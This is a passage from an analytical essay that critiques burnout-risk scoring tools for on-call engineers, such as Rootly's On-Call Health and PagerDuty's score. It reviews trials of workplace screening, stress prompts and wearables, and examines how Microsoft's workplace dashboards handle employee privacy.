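Rootly AI Labs wrote that the program "uses Christina Maslach's Burnout Assessment Inventory", meaning the Maslach Burnout Inventory (MBI). But the MBI is a questionnaire, and this program asked engineers nothing. It took the names of the three MBI dimensions and computed each one from work records:

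- **Exhaustion** rises with more incidents than is normal for the team, more work outside nine to five, longer repairs, and several incidents within four hours.
- **Depersonalisation** rises with frequent escalation, handling incidents alone, slowing response times, and short messages about how an incident was resolved.
- **Accomplishment** rises with successful and increasingly fast repairs, work on severe incidents, and good documentation.

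If the company also connects GitHub, each dimension is 70% incident data and 30% GitHub data. The program then combines the three dimensions, reversing accomplishment because a low value is the bad sign:

$$\text{score} = 0.4E + 0.3D + 0.3(10 - A)$$

The table shows how the program would turn six invented component scores into a total for Maya, a hypothetical engineer who has had a rough month on call.

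| Dimension | Incident data | GitHub data | Combined | Adds to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustion (*E*) | 7 | 5 | 6.4 | 2.56 |
| Depersonalisation (*D*) | 4 | 6 | 4.6 | 1.38 |
| Accomplishment (*A*) | 6 | 4 | 5.4 | 1.38 |
| **Total** | | | | **5.32** |

A total of 5.32 is "medium risk", the band from 4.0 to 6.9, for which Rootly AI Labs recommended intervention. It described low risk, below that band, as healthy and recommended immediate action for high risk, above it. Someone exactly in the middle of every scale would score 5.0, which also falls in the band where it recommended intervention.

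Rootly's formula adds up the dimensions, whereas the MBI scores them separately because a person can be worn out without being cynical or ineffective. Adding them lets good scores on two dimensions cancel out a very bad score on the third. An engineer with an exhaustion score of 9.5, no detachment and a perfect record of repairs gets 3.8, which is low risk. A company would presumably most want to hear about this conscientious engineer, who answers every page and fixes everything. Rootly AI Labs gave no source for the 40/30/30 weights or the 70/30 split.

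Some of the inputs are also hard to defend. Frequent escalation and handling incidents alone both count as detachment, so an engineer can raise the score whether or not they ask for help. An engineer may write short resolution messages because they no longer care, or because it is four in the morning and "restarted the database" is enough explanation. An engineer who has an AI assistant write the message would look more engaged.

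The program treated three to eight GitHub commits a week as the "sweet spot" for accomplishment. But how often people commit is largely habit, and one engineer may save a day's work as a single commit while another saves it as ten. At the software company that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied, the average developer made about 18 commits a week in early 2025, and the number later nearly doubled.

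Across the three dimensions, GitHub data can shift the total score by up to three points, about the width of the medium band. With her incident scores unchanged, Maya could score anywhere from 3.64 to 6.64 depending on her GitHub activity. The program also had to match each engineer to a GitHub account. In the example output that Rootly AI Labs published, it had matched 15 of 40 people, and the company would have to enter the other 25 by hand.

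### From burnout to overwork

A web version followed in July 2025, still with the three Maslach dimensions. In September, Sylvain Kalache, the head of Rootly AI Labs and a former site reliability engineer, announced a public test version. In *Introducing On-Call Health*, Kalache (2025) claimed only "inspiration" from the MBI and another questionnaire, the Copenhagen Burnout Inventory. By the full launch in February 2026, the tool had a new name and description. Rootly AI Labs' *On-Call Health* presents it as a way to find signs that incident responders are overworked, and replaces the three dimensions with "personal overwork risk" and "work-related overwork risk". These look like the Copenhagen inventory's scales for personal burnout and work-related burnout, with "burnout" changed to "overwork risk".

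The current tool calculates a score from 0 to 100 using two kinds of data, according to *Your on-call team Is burning out* (Kalache, 2026). The first comes from paging, coding and ticketing software, and includes the number and severity of incidents, alerts outside working hours, consecutive days with incidents, and other assigned work. The second comes from optional check-ins in the chat program Slack, where engineers report how they feel. Companies can change how much each signal counts, so the same score may mean different things at different companies.

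Dropping the word "burnout" is a significant concession. A program can count night-time alerts correctly without anyone having to decide whether short messages are a sign of cynicism. A count such as "nine alerts between midnight and six last week" is useful whatever the engineer's state of mind. Kalache also acknowledges that a high score does not always mean something is wrong, because some engineers thrive on serious incidents.

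The concession is incomplete, though. The first new dimension still includes "physical and psychological fatigue", which paging logs do not record. Rootly's product page, *Catch exhaustion before it burns out your engineers*, sorts individuals into four bands: "Maintain balance" (0–24), "Monitor risk" (25–49), "Early intervention" (50–74) and "Immediate action" (75–100). A manager who sees a name in the top band will probably take it as a judgement about the person, not the alerts. Rootly also returned to its earlier language in a May 2026 talk, *The Science of On-Call Burnout*, in which Kalache again explained the tool with Maslach's model and promised "a framework for detecting burnout before it becomes a resignation".

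### What a personal baseline can and can't show

The other main change is that the tool now compares each engineer's current load with their own usual load. Kalache argues that a fixed limit is unfair because a number of incidents that is routine for a ten-year veteran may overwhelm someone six months into their first rotation.

This only partly solves the problem Kalache describes. Suppose the veteran and the newcomer have both had four alerts a night since the newcomer started. Neither load looks unusual because neither has changed, even if the newcomer is close to quitting. A baseline records an engineer's usual load, so finding out how much they can handle takes a separate measurement. The check-ins might provide it if the newcomer answers honestly.

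An engineer whose load has always been too high presents the same problem. The first version had a similar weakness because it compared incident counts with the team's norm, and on an overloaded team everyone looks normal. A fixed limit would catch both cases. Kalache cites a limit of two or three incidents per shift from Google's book on site reliability engineering. A team that has had eight per shift for two years would still exceed it.

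Rootly may already be using some fixed standard. Kalache writes that a company setting up the tool might immediately spot people who are "already running hot", which a comparison with each person's own past could hardly show on the first day. The limits of the four bands are also fixed. A fixed standard would be sensible, but it does not fit the product page, where Rootly says the tool avoids fixed thresholds and comparisons between people.

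The tool could also give more weight to nights on call when nothing happens. People sleep worse just from being on call, but a score based only on incident counts would rate a week of seven quiet nights on duty the same as a week off. Rootly's software already counts shifts and hours on call, so adding them to the score would take little effort.

### Has anyone tested the score?

Rootly does not appear to have published any test of either version against a burnout questionnaire, sleep records, sick leave or resignations. It nevertheless tells customers in a changelog entry that they can "quantify burnout risk with a validated framework". Researchers have validated the MBI questionnaire, but that doesn't validate a score that contains none of its questions. Engineering teams at Weights & Biases and Brex helped shape the scoring, according to the launch page. Their feedback may well have made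 the tool more useful, but it can't show whether people with high scores are doing worse.

The closest thing to a published test comes from a competitor, PagerDuty. An older company blog post, *Answer to the Ultimate Question of (On-Call) Life, the Universe, and Everything*, describes a score from 0 to 100 computed from PagerDuty's paging data alone. Someone who gets no alerts scores 100, and the score accounts for the time of day, how often alerts arrive and how many days in a row they come. PagerDuty compared 50,000 responders and found that those who averaged 71 or higher were more likely to stay with their employer for over 18 months.

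The finding is based on a real outcome and a huge sample, which makes it plausible that bad rotas make people leave. But PagerDuty does not report how much more likely these people were to stay, or how it arrived at 71. Senior engineers may both stay longer and get fewer night shifts, in which case the alerts need not be the cause. The post's warning that people at or below the limit "will leave and find another job" also goes well beyond the finding.

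In the same talk, Kalache claims that "observed data beats asking" because people tend to tell their manager they are fine when asked. They probably do, but a company can also ask through a confidential questionnaire. In Lou and colleagues' study of trainee physicians, an earlier answer about burnout was a better predictor than activity logs. Night-time alerts may be more informative than those logs because they can clearly do harm by disrupting sleep, but this would have to be checked.

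A useful study would give a few hundred on-call engineers a burnout questionnaire and some questions about sleep, then repeat them six months later. It would test whether On-Call Health's score predicts exhaustion better than a plain count of night-time alerts. If it doesn't, companies could use the count instead and stop collecting commit, ticket and Slack data on their staff.

### What a manager can change

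The best argument for On-Call Health is that it points to things a company can fix. A wristband that detects a bad mood doesn't show the manager what caused it. If a graph shows that one engineer's night-time alerts have doubled, the manager could, for example, have the recurring fault fixed, turn off alerts that need no action, or put more people on the rota. This fits job demands-resources theory, which places the causes of burnout in the job. Kalache gives the example of a whole team whose scores rise after it moves to a new system, where the sensible response is to fix the system or hire more people, without needing to look at individuals.

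Evidence of overload can also help engineers themselves. An engineer who can show 40 alerts in a month, most of them at night and most of them false alarms, has a much better case for a change than one who only says the rota is unbearable.

However, changing the rota can move the problem to other engineers. Bumpstead and colleagues found only 17 studies of ways to manage fatigue in on-call workers. Limits on working hours generally reduced fatigue but often increased workload. With six engineers on a rota, each is on call for nearly nine weeks a year. If the manager permanently removes the engineer with the highest score and doesn't add staff, each of the other five is on call for more than ten weeks, and their scores may soon rise too.

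Rootly has automated part of this decision. Its connector for AI assistants can check a week's rota, list the people at risk who are due to be on call, and recommend "safe replacements". An engineer with a low score might therefore get extra shifts. The check-ins feed into the score, so engineers who understand this have a reason to report feeling worse than they do. An engineer hoping for promotion, though, has a reason to keep saying "fine", as Kalache complains people do in meetings.

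### Who can see the scores

Rootly designed On-Call Health for managers to use with named people. Kalache suggests that managers and engineers look at the data together in one-to-one meetings, which is the friendliest way to use it because the engineer sees the same graph and can explain it. But the same score can lead a manager to pass someone over for a demanding project. PagerDuty's service went further and sent a weekly email naming the three responders, teams and systems with the worst scores. The email was meant to get them help, but it is still uncomfortable for a responder to be named in it.

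The scores can also leave the company. The first version had an optional mode that let managers ask a language model about the results, using a model from OpenAI or Anthropic or one hosted by Hugging Face. The current tool writes AI summaries for "stakeholders", and On-Call Health's *oncallhealth-mcp* lets assistants such as Claude and GitHub Copilot fetch the full results of what it still calls a "burnout analysis". Running the tool on the company's own servers keeps the database in-house, but any results that someone sends to an outside assistant still leave the company.

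Access controls are therefore important, but Rootly has published little about them. In September 2025, Kalache announced that permissions management would arrive within days. The security features that Rootly AI Labs listed in early 2026 protect the data from outsiders: login through Google or GitHub, encrypted access tokens, secure connections and checks on user input. The list doesn't include roles that control which colleagues can see an engineer's score, or a step where engineers consent to the analysis. The check-ins are optional, but Rootly AI Labs doesn't describe a way to opt out of having data from paging, GitHub and other sources analyzed. The software may have undocumented settings, so a company should check before connecting it to real staff.

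Everyone on a team can see the on-call rota, and colleagues usually know who was alerted on a given night. Counting those alerts therefore reveals little that is new, which makes it one of the least intrusive measures available. It is more intrusive to combine the counts with late commits and answers about mood, then label a named engineer "Immediate action". A team could keep the useful part by sharing only its total night-time alerts and hours on call, and letting each engineer decide whether to show a manager the rest.

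## Does a warning help? Trials of screening, feedback and stress-reduction prompts

An on-call score in the "Immediate action" band helps an engineer only if the warning is correct, it comes early enough to act on, someone acts on it, and the action works. The benefit must also outweigh the harm that false alarms do to people who were fine. Accuracy studies test only whether the warning is correct, though the BurnRiSc study also looked at how early it came.

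Many of the people a detector flags can drop out before they benefit. The most detailed figures come from a Dutch hospital trial covered in *Workplace mental health screening*, a review of controlled trials by Strudwick, Gayed and colleagues (2023). A questionnaire indicated problems in 151 nurses and other health staff, but only 51 of them went to the consultation they were entitled to with an occupational physician, a doctor who looks after employees' health. If a detector flagged 60 of 100 developers with burnout in time, which was BurnRiSc's rate for people who later disclosed it, and those developers responded as the hospital staff did, about 20 would go to a consultation.

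| Step | Basis for the estimate | Developers left |
|---|---|---|
| The detector flags them in time | 6 of 10 open-source developers | 60 |
| They go to the consultation | 51 of 151 hospital staff | 20 |
| They report receiving advice | 18 of 35 | 10 |
| They follow the advice | 16 of 20 | 8 |
| They feel that it helped | 9 of 15 | 5 |

The table combines data from very different groups of people, and its last three rows are each based on a handful of answers, so the final number is only an illustration. It does show where improvement would help. A perfect detector that flagged all 100 in time would raise the final number from five to eight. Getting every flagged developer to the consultation, with the same imperfect detector, would raise it to 15.

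### What happens after a questionnaire flags someone

Strudwick and colleagues reviewed 12,328 records and found only eight controlled trials of mental health screening at work, with 2,940 employees in total. None focused on software developers. In most trials, the control group filled in the same questionnaire but was not told the result. The trials are therefore a good guide to what a detector could achieve, because they test whether telling people their results helps.

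The reviewers separated trials in which screening led to feedback, advice or a referral from trials in which it led directly to treatment that the control group could not get. Across three trials of advice or referral, the effect on symptoms was −0.07 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.15), where a negative number means fewer symptoms. Across four trials of direct access to treatment, it was −0.22 (−0.42 to −0.02). If improvements are normally distributed, a random person offered treatment would improve more than a random person in the control group about 56% of the time, compared with 52% for advice or referral and 50% if there were no effect.

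Strudwick and colleagues have low certainty in both results. The difference of 0.15 between them could easily be due to chance with so few people. The individual trials seem to support treatment somewhat more strongly than the averages do.

| Where | What people got after screening | How many took it up | Mental health afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch hospital | Consultation with an occupational physician | 34% | No difference |
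| Same hospital | A choice of online self-help courses | 5% | No difference in depression or anxiety |
| Various US workplaces | Automated phone calls with education and referral | 78% answered a follow-up call | Less depression at 3 months, but not at 6 |
| UK civil service | Health advice, with coaching for one group | All of the coached group attended the opening course | No difference |
| Dutch bank | 7 to 12 therapy sessions with a psychologist | 55% | Less depression at 6 and 12 months |
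| Large US companies | Phone support to start therapy or medication and keep it up | 90% had a first call | Less depression at 6 and 12 months |

The two programmes with a lasting effect on depression both put people in touch with a professional who treated them or arranged treatment. The online courses show that access does little good if people don't use it. But we can't tell from the successful trials how much of the benefit came from screening and how much from therapy. Strudwick and colleagues ask whether the same therapy would have helped as much if employers had offered it to anyone who wanted it. For a software company, offering therapy this way would be much simpler than building a detector and would require no monitoring.

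Screening might still reach people who would never volunteer, but it can take a lot of effort. The Dutch bank sent its questionnaire to 23,973 employees, and 9,157 returned it. After excluding people who were already absent or in treatment, among others, the researchers randomised 139. They offered therapy to 69, and about 38 took it up. Those offered therapy had shorter sickness absences over the first year than those who were not. After five years this difference had disappeared, but fewer of their employment contracts had ended.

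The one measurable benefit of advice alone was that people in two trials reported fewer problems with functioning at work six months later (−0.27). At the Dutch hospital, staff who received their results were also more likely to seek help at three months, but not at six. A very large trial in the British armed forces, which the review excluded because it concerned soldiers, found no effect of screening on symptoms or help-seeking 10 to 24 months later.

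Companies want a detector to decide who most needs attention, and a Belgian hospital tested something close to this. In one group, staff filled in an online questionnaire, and only the 20% with the most worrying answers got a referral to the occupational physician. In the other group, the hospital invited everyone to see the physician. Stress and sickness absence were no worse in the targeted group, and the smaller number of referrals must have saved the physicians a lot of time. But staff in the targeted group trusted the physician less, and their general mental health was worse at the 18-month follow-up, which took place during the pandemic. Both findings are uncertain because the researchers assigned only some of the participants at random. Still, a routine conversation may help even people whom no detector would pick out.

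### Does it matter when the prompt comes?

A wearable or laptop program could also offer help at the moment someone is stressed, which researchers call a just-in-time intervention. The help is usually something small, such as a minute of breathing exercises, so a false alarm does little harm. The question is whether prompts work better when a sensor triggers them than when they arrive at scheduled times.

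*Design of Digital Workplace Stress-Reduction Intervention Systems* (Howe, Morshed and colleagues, 2022) reports a four-week study of 86 people by Microsoft researchers. The study compared stress-reduction exercises that participants scheduled themselves with exercises that a system suggested when it estimated that they were stressed. People with sensor-timed prompts completed significantly more exercises, but their stress did not fall significantly more, either right after an exercise or over the whole study. They said that the prompts made them feel accountable but wanted some say in the timing. The system seems to have worked as a reminder, which could be sent without sensors.

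*Effectiveness of 2 Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for Reducing Stress* (Schwerdtfeger, Tatschl and Rominger, 2025) reports two studies with 60 and 50 people, most of them students. Each participant wore a heart monitor, which was calibrated over the first day to how that person's heart rate variability (HRV) changed with movement. After that, a minute counted as suspicious if HRV was at least half a standard deviation below the predicted value. For example, if the prediction for someone sitting still was 40 milliseconds and the standard deviation was 10, any value of 35 or less would count. Thirteen suspicious minutes out of 28 triggered a prompt on the person's phone. Other prompts came at random times.

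After every prompt in the first study, people rated their stress, breathed slowly for a minute and rated their stress again. Their stress fell by an average of 0.12 points on a five-point scale, about the same after random prompts as after sensor-triggered ones. Two thirds of the participants never received a sensor-triggered prompt, so this comparison depends on 20 people. The second study is more convincing because 44 of the 50 participants received at least one sensor-triggered prompt. Stress fell by 0.07 points, again regardless of the trigger. Whether people paid attention to their breath or looked at a nearby object also made no significant difference to stress.

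HRV did rise more after sensor-triggered prompts. It would be expected to recover from a low point anyway, but Schwerdtfeger and colleagues also looked at similar low points when the phone sent no prompt, and HRV rose less after those. The timing of prompts may therefore affect the heart even if people don't notice a difference. For the stress people did notice, prompts at set times would have worked about as well.

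Even the small drop in stress may not come from the exercises, since people may rate their stress lower the second time they answer, and every prompt led to an exercise, which left no comparison without one. *Feasibility and Acceptability of a Mindfulness App Intervention for Healthcare Worker Families* (Lee, Basha and colleagues, 2026), a pilot with 102 health-care workers and co-parents, included that comparison. Each day for 30 days, it randomly gave each participant a guided exercise, a notification suggesting one, or nothing. Software companies could easily copy this design, because each person serves as their own control.

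More elaborate systems have not clearly done better. In *Multimodal Personalized Mobile Health Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Occupational Stress Management* (Kunas, Jung and colleagues, 2026), 46 employees used a wristband and an app for six weeks. The app offered short exercises from a set of 179 when the wristband's readings suggested stress or when people reported a bad mood. Daily ratings of chronic stress fell from 3.13 in the first week to 2.92 in the last. Work-related stress did not change, and one heart measure changed in a way that suggests more stress. Every participant used the app, so it is unclear whether the ratings would have fallen without it. Participants found the app easier to use as the weeks went on but tended to be less satisfied with it, and some complained about the daily demands of the app and the sensor.

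Personalisation made no difference to the results either. One version of the app learned from each person's own ratings of the exercises, and the other from the whole group's ratings. Ratings may be the wrong thing to learn from, because an app that relies on them could gradually drop the most effective exercises. In the Microsoft study, people gave their highest ratings to exercises that took little effort, but the ones that took more effort reduced stress the most.

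### A randomised trial of a burnout alert

No published trial appears to have randomised software developers to a burnout or stress alert. *Wearable Biosensor Monitoring, Machine Learning–Based Burnout Risk Prediction...* (Zhang, 2026) reports the most direct test in any occupation, a 16-week trial of 218 full-time health-care and knowledge workers in the United Kingdom. One group wore a device and received help whenever a model predicted burnout risk. A second group only wore the device, and a third had neither the device nor the help. The main outcome was the score on the general version of the Maslach Burnout Inventory.

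The devices recorded HRV, skin conductance, skin temperature, movement and sleep. A combination of three models used 64 features, including people's own answers about how they felt, to predict whether burnout risk would begin within 48 hours, with an AUC of 0.78. The system flagged 74% of the risk periods and correctly gave no warning in 80% of the others.

After 16 weeks, burnout had fallen by 0.48 points more in the alert group than in the group with no device, which Zhang describes as a medium effect. But the alert group did not do significantly better than the group that only wore the device. The second comparison tests early warning, because both groups wore the device but only one received alerts and the help that came with them. The trial therefore provides no good evidence that the alerts themselves reduced burnout.

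The trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit. If its three groups were equal in size, each had about 73 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of nearly half a standard deviation but not a smaller one. The review by Strudwick and colleagues found that screening plus treatment had an effect less than half that size, which a trial like this would usually miss.

The false alarms could also be tiresome. If the system made one prediction every two days, a person who was never at risk would receive about 11 false alarms in 16 weeks. Zhang acknowledges this burden. Burnout develops over months, so it is also doubtful that it can have an "onset" within 48 hours. The model may have been predicting a run of bad days. One of its three most important signals was the ratio of slow to fast variations in the heartbeat. Kunas and colleagues, whose app study found that this ratio rose while reported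 stress fell, call it unreliable in data from everyday wearables.

Zhang also reports that accurate predictions and engagement with the help together accounted for the effect on burnout. This is not good evidence for the alerts, because the people who got accurate predictions were not chosen at random. People who wore the device conscientiously probably gave the model better data and also made more use of the help.

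### Can a watch help without an alert?

Wearing a device might reduce burnout by itself, which could explain why the alerts added so little. Dyrbye, West and colleagues (2025) tested for this effect in *Smartwatch Use and Physician Well-Being* by randomly assigning 184 American physicians to get a Garmin watch either immediately or after six months. The watch showed them their sleep, heart rate, activity and a stress score, but no burnout alert.

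At six months, 41.2% of the physicians with a watch had burnout, compared with 50.5% of those still waiting for one. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.21), but it became barely significant (p = 0.046) after the researchers adjusted for burnout at the start and for characteristics such as specialty and working hours. The adjustment is reasonable because the watch group began with more burnout (50.0% against 42.9%). After adjustment, the odds of burnout were 54% lower with a watch, though the confidence interval runs from 1% to 79% lower.

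Average scores for exhaustion and depersonalisation, which retain more information than a yes-or-no cutoff, did not differ significantly after the same adjustment, and neither did stress, sleepiness or quality of life. Dyrbye and colleagues argue that all of these would have improved if the physicians had merely expected to feel better. That is a fair point, but a result this close to the threshold for significance may also be partly due to chance. The physicians with watches also received newsletters and technical support, which may have made them feel that the hospital cared about them.

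The benefit, if real, probably did not come from the stress score. In the year-long Tesserae study, Garmin's score did not correlate with the stress people reported. Perhaps the physicians noticed how little they slept and went to bed earlier. The researchers don't know which habits changed, if any. They are only beginning to examine whether the watch data can predict anything, according to CU Anschutz, the medical campus where Dyrbye works.

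More feedback is not necessarily better. *The Effects of Self-Monitoring Using a Smartwatch and Smartphone App* (De Vries, Delahaij and colleagues, 2025) followed 79 Dutch police officers through five weeks without a watch and five weeks with one. Eight of 15 measures of stress awareness, confidence and well-being improved slightly more in the weeks with the watch. About half of the officers also got daily questions, personal weekly reports and meetings with colleagues. These officers recovered better after work than the others, but their sleep and their confidence in changing their habits improved less. The additions made no difference on the other 12 measures. The study assigned whole teams to one version or the other, not at random, and the weeks with the watch always came second.

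Further trials may settle some of this, though none of those described here is about software developers. *Adaptive Just-in-Time Intervention to Reduce Everyday Stress Responses* is the protocol for a trial with 213 people. The comparison group also monitors itself intensively but gets only general advice on stress, so the trial could show what the timed help adds. Tulane University's *LA-CEAL 4.0* (2023) tested whether live stress readings make health-care workers more willing to do something about burnout. Another trial, listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, gives 45 participants either surveys alone or surveys plus a wearable and a personal report every two weeks.

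### Breathing exercises and other programmes for the worker

A company that flags a developer has to offer some help, and the easiest help to offer is a course or an app. *Employee well-being outcomes from individual-level mental health interventions* (Fleming, 2024) compared participants in such programmes with non-participants among 46,336 workers in 233 British organisations, and found that the participants were no better off. In an earlier working paper, *Estimating effects of individual-level workplace mental wellbeing interventions* (2023), Fleming criticises much of the research on these programmes for using weak methods, studying too few people, or focusing more on money than on health.

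The large sample makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it can't correct for the main weakness, that workers chose whether to take part. People probably sign up for a stress course because they are stressed. If participants started out 0.1 standard deviations worse than their colleagues and the course improved their well-being by the same amount, the survey would find no difference between the groups even though the course had helped. Participants may instead have started out better off, since people with time for a course may be under less pressure. Researchers can't tell which is true from a single survey.

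Randomised trials avoid this problem, and some have good results. In one reported by ConsultantLive, a digital meditation programme reduced employees' stress compared with a waiting list, and the improvement was still present after four months. But people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, which can make any programme look better. The findings don't necessarily conflict, because a good app may help volunteers who use it regularly while the usual mix of programmes does little for the average employee who tries one.

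Research with software developers is more limited. For *Take a deep breath*, Penzenstadler, Torkar and Martinez Montes (2021) ran a 12-week online programme for developers and other computer workers, then ran an eight-week version. Each week, participants heard a talk about well-being and did a breathing exercise as a group. They also kept a daily journal. The team chose breathing partly because almost anyone can do it and partly because anxious people can find it hard to sit still and meditate.

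By the end, participants more often reported being in good spirits and feeling calm and relaxed. Penzenstadler and colleagues conclude that the programme was effective, but they had no comparison group. People may join such a programme at a low point and feel better some weeks later anyway. Meeting others each week may also have helped, especially during a pandemic when many were working alone. Penzenstadler is also a certified practitioner of the breathing tradition the programme draws on. The exercises may still work, and the similar result in a second group makes a fluke less likely, but the study can't show how much of the improvement the exercises caused.

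A controlled experiment by den Heijer and others, which Penzenstadler and colleagues describe, comes closer to a proper test. Agile software teams did three minutes of breathing exercises at the start of their daily meeting for a month. They found the exercises useful and improved significantly on some of the measures, which covered listening, decision-making, the effectiveness of meetings and emotional responses. Most of these concern how a team works together, so the result is limited evidence about burnout. Both breathing studies offered the exercises to all participants, without first screening for people at risk. If the exercises do help, a whole team can do them every day without a detector to decide who needs them.

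### Changing the work instead

In comments published in *Study finds no evidence that individual-level mental health interventions improve employees' well-being* (2024), Fleming describes growing agreement that "organizations have to change the workplace and not just the worker". Fleming concludes from the survey only that improving employees' well-being will take more ambition. The survey did not compare individual programmes with workplace changes, so it can't show whether changing the workplace would do more good. But the case for changing the workplace fits job demands-resources theory, in which a meditation app may help someone cope with an impossible deadline but doesn't change the deadline.

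The best direct evidence on changing the work comes from health care. *The effects of different types of organisational workplace mental health interventions* (2024), a review by Aust and colleagues, found that these interventions can improve health-care workers' mental health and are especially good at reducing burnout. The evidence was strongest for interventions that changed the working environment. Results in small and medium-sized companies were mixed. The Mental Elf, a site that discusses mental health research, notes that organisational approaches have been studied less than individual ones, and that critics doubt whether they are feasible on a large scale.

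Researchers have tested reducing paperwork in a randomised trial. 2 Minute Medicine reports that 66 health-care providers were given an AI system that listens to appointments and drafts the notes. They started using it in three waves, six weeks apart and in random order, and it reduced their exhaustion from work. Nobody had to identify who was burned out beforehand. For developers, removing false night-time alerts would be a closer match than providing a coding agent, because managers may respond to the agent by raising targets, as some of the developers surveyed by Feng and colleagues complained.

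Screening could still help a company find departments with more symptoms and direct help there, as Strudwick and colleagues suggest. They warn, however, that people may hide symptoms if they doubt their answers are confidential. This use of screening needs only department averages, and it makes the company responsible for acting.

### Harm from the warning itself

None of the eight screening trials provided usable data on harm to participants, so nobody can yet weigh it against the benefits. Strudwick and colleagues list several risks. Flagging someone can make a bad fortnight look like an illness, lead them to dwell on their symptoms, or expose them to stigma. In one trial, at Dutch meat-processing plants, workers who went through a screening and counselling programme were less productive than the control group and more likely to have long sickness absences. This could be chance, or the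 programme may have persuaded some people to take leave they needed, but it is impossible to tell without data on harm.

Many workers distrust screening. In *Values and preferences related to workplace mental health programs and interventions*, an international survey, screening raised more concern about stigma and judgement than any other kind of programme, and respondents were least likely to recommend it. Some saw a use for it if it was voluntary and private and led to real support.

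Prompts can also add to the stress they are meant to relieve. *Under Pressure* (2025), a study of office workers, found that stress remains disabling long after the event that caused it, which may leave people less able to respond to a suggestion on a screen. It also found that looking back over their own data had mixed long-term effects on workers. A message about breathing is of little use to a developer who is trying to restore a failed database, and a chart of last month's bad nights may add to their worries.

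Flagging a worker also tends to make burnout that worker's problem to solve. Strudwick and colleagues point out that advice alone leaves it to the worker to find help, pay for it and get past the stigma. If the cause is an on-call rota with too few engineers, the company can send them a warning and a link to an app, then claim to have acted. The engineers would still get as many night-time alerts, and using the app would add to their work.

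A trial with developers could measure both the benefit and the harm. In some teams, nobody would receive scores. In others, each developer would see their own. In the rest, the manager would have to reduce the workload if the team's average score was high. Everyone would complete the Oldenburg Burnout Inventory and answer questions about worry and how colleagues treat them, both at the start and six months later. The trial would need about 325 people in each group to reliably detect an effect as large as that of screening plus treatment, and more if it assigned whole teams to groups. Few software companies could run a trial this large alone, but several could run one together.

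## When the employer holds the data: workplace dashboards and what workers say about them

Employers already hold much of the data that burnout detectors use. Email, calendar and chat programs log who writes to whom and when, and their supplier can turn these logs into a dashboard without installing anything new. Microsoft did this in the autumn of 2020 and withdrew the most detailed part about a week after protests began.

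### Microsoft's Productivity Score

Microsoft launched Productivity Score to help companies measure how well they used Microsoft 365, its package of office programs. A company could earn up to 100 points in each of eight categories. Five were about people, such as communication and meetings, and three were about technology, such as network connections.

The dashboard also included a table of named employees. According to Office Watch's *How bad is the Microsoft 365 Productivity Score really*, the table's columns included each person's country, when they were last active, and on how many of the last 28 days they had sent email, used chat or posted on Yammer, Microsoft's social network for companies. Suppose a developer spends most of a month working alone on a difficult bug. The table might show that they sent email on 7 days and used chat on 5, while a colleague sent email on 19 and used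 chat on 20. These numbers don't show who did more work, or whether the developer was concentrating or had withdrawn.

The Independent's *Microsoft tool lets employers watch staff and award ‘productivity scores’* reports that the function was on by default. Privacy campaigners objected that managers could look up individuals who wrote fewer emails or took less part in group chats (9to5Mac, 2020, citing the Guardian). ITPro's *Microsoft anonymises Productivity Score feature after privacy backlash* quotes at length the best-known critic, Wolfie Christl of Cracked Labs, a research institute in Vienna. Christl also objected that Microsoft was gaining the power to invent arbitrary measures that would affect millions of people's working lives. This objection would hold even if nobody's name appeared, because a company that wants a higher score has to get its staff to send the kinds of message that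 Microsoft counts.

Microsoft had expected some of this. In the launch announcement, it insisted that the product was "not a work monitoring tool" and said that customers could hide the names, that only people with certain administrative roles could open the page, and that the data were aggregated over 28 days. The last point is a weak defence, because a 28-day figure can still describe one person, and aggregation protects privacy by combining data from different people.

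On 1 December, Microsoft (2020) removed the names and limited the five categories about people to totals for the whole organisation. It also said that the product "was never designed to score individual users". That was true of the headline score, but the table had listed individual users by name. The three technology categories kept device identifiers, which an IT department can usually match to employees, although these categories cover crashes and connections, not messages.

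In 2022 Microsoft replaced the product with Adoption Score and repeated the promise about individuals. In a comment on the announcement, *Introducing Adoption Score* (Bell, 2022), a customer complained that for a company with more than 50,000 users, fully anonymous data was "basically just a fancy picture". The customer wanted figures by country or job level to decide who needed training. This request is reasonable, and it shows why a promise to report only on large groups is hard to keep.

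### Private advice and group reports

Microsoft's reports on working habits are in another product, Viva Insights, which keeps advice for employees separate from reports for managers. Each employee has a page showing how much time they spend in meetings or on email. According to Microsoft's *Privacy guide for Personal Insights*, nobody else can open this page, and the results are stored in the employee's mailbox. A developer could use it to notice that they are working more in the evenings. But the figures come from emails and calendar entries on the employer's system, so the employer could work out similar figures by other means.

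Managers get averages for their team, subject to two limits described in Microsoft's *Configure manager settings*. Managers receive reports only if their team meets the minimum team size, which can't be set below five people, including the manager. Results are hidden for any week in which the number of active people falls below the minimum group size, which must also be at least five.

Analysts, who prepare reports for the whole company, can get one row of data per person, with a code in place of the email address. Ellur (2021), in *Viva Insights Privacy Policies*, acknowledges that some risk of identification remains. The rows can include details that the company has uploaded, such as job and location, so if only one database engineer works in Oslo, the code does little to conceal that person's identity.

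Employees can keep their behaviour out of these rows if the company has enabled that option. But according to Microsoft's *Customize Viva Insights privacy settings*, opting out doesn't remove them from group averages or cover their use of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

### How an average can reveal one person

Suppose a team has six members, including the manager, and a report gives their average hours of evening work. In the first week the average is 5.0. In the second week Tom is on holiday, and the average for the other five is 3.6. Both weeks meet the minimum of five. The manager can multiply each average by the number of people and subtract:

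$$6 \times 5.0 - 5 \times 3.6 = 12$$

If the others worked as usual, Tom did 12 hours of evening work in the first week. This is a rough estimate. It would be off by 2.5 hours if each of the others had worked half an hour more or less than the week before, but Tom would still clearly be doing far more than the rest. In a group of 50, the same half-hour change by the other 49 would shift the estimate by 24.5 hours, making it useless. The method works just as well on burnout scores, by comparing the group's average before and after someone joins or leaves.

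Ellur warns of this problem in groups of fewer than ten and also uses the example of a holiday. NHS Education for Scotland (NES), a public health employer, gives managers no figures for teams of fewer than ten, according to NES's *Microsoft Viva Insights*.

Comparing two overlapping groups in the same week reveals even more, because nobody's habits have had time to change. If one chart covers all six developers and another only the five who work in the main office, subtraction gives the sixth developer's exact figure, apart from rounding. Microsoft's *Viva Glint Ask the Experts series* (2024) explains that its survey tool, Viva Glint, restricts filters and hides some additional results to prevent this.

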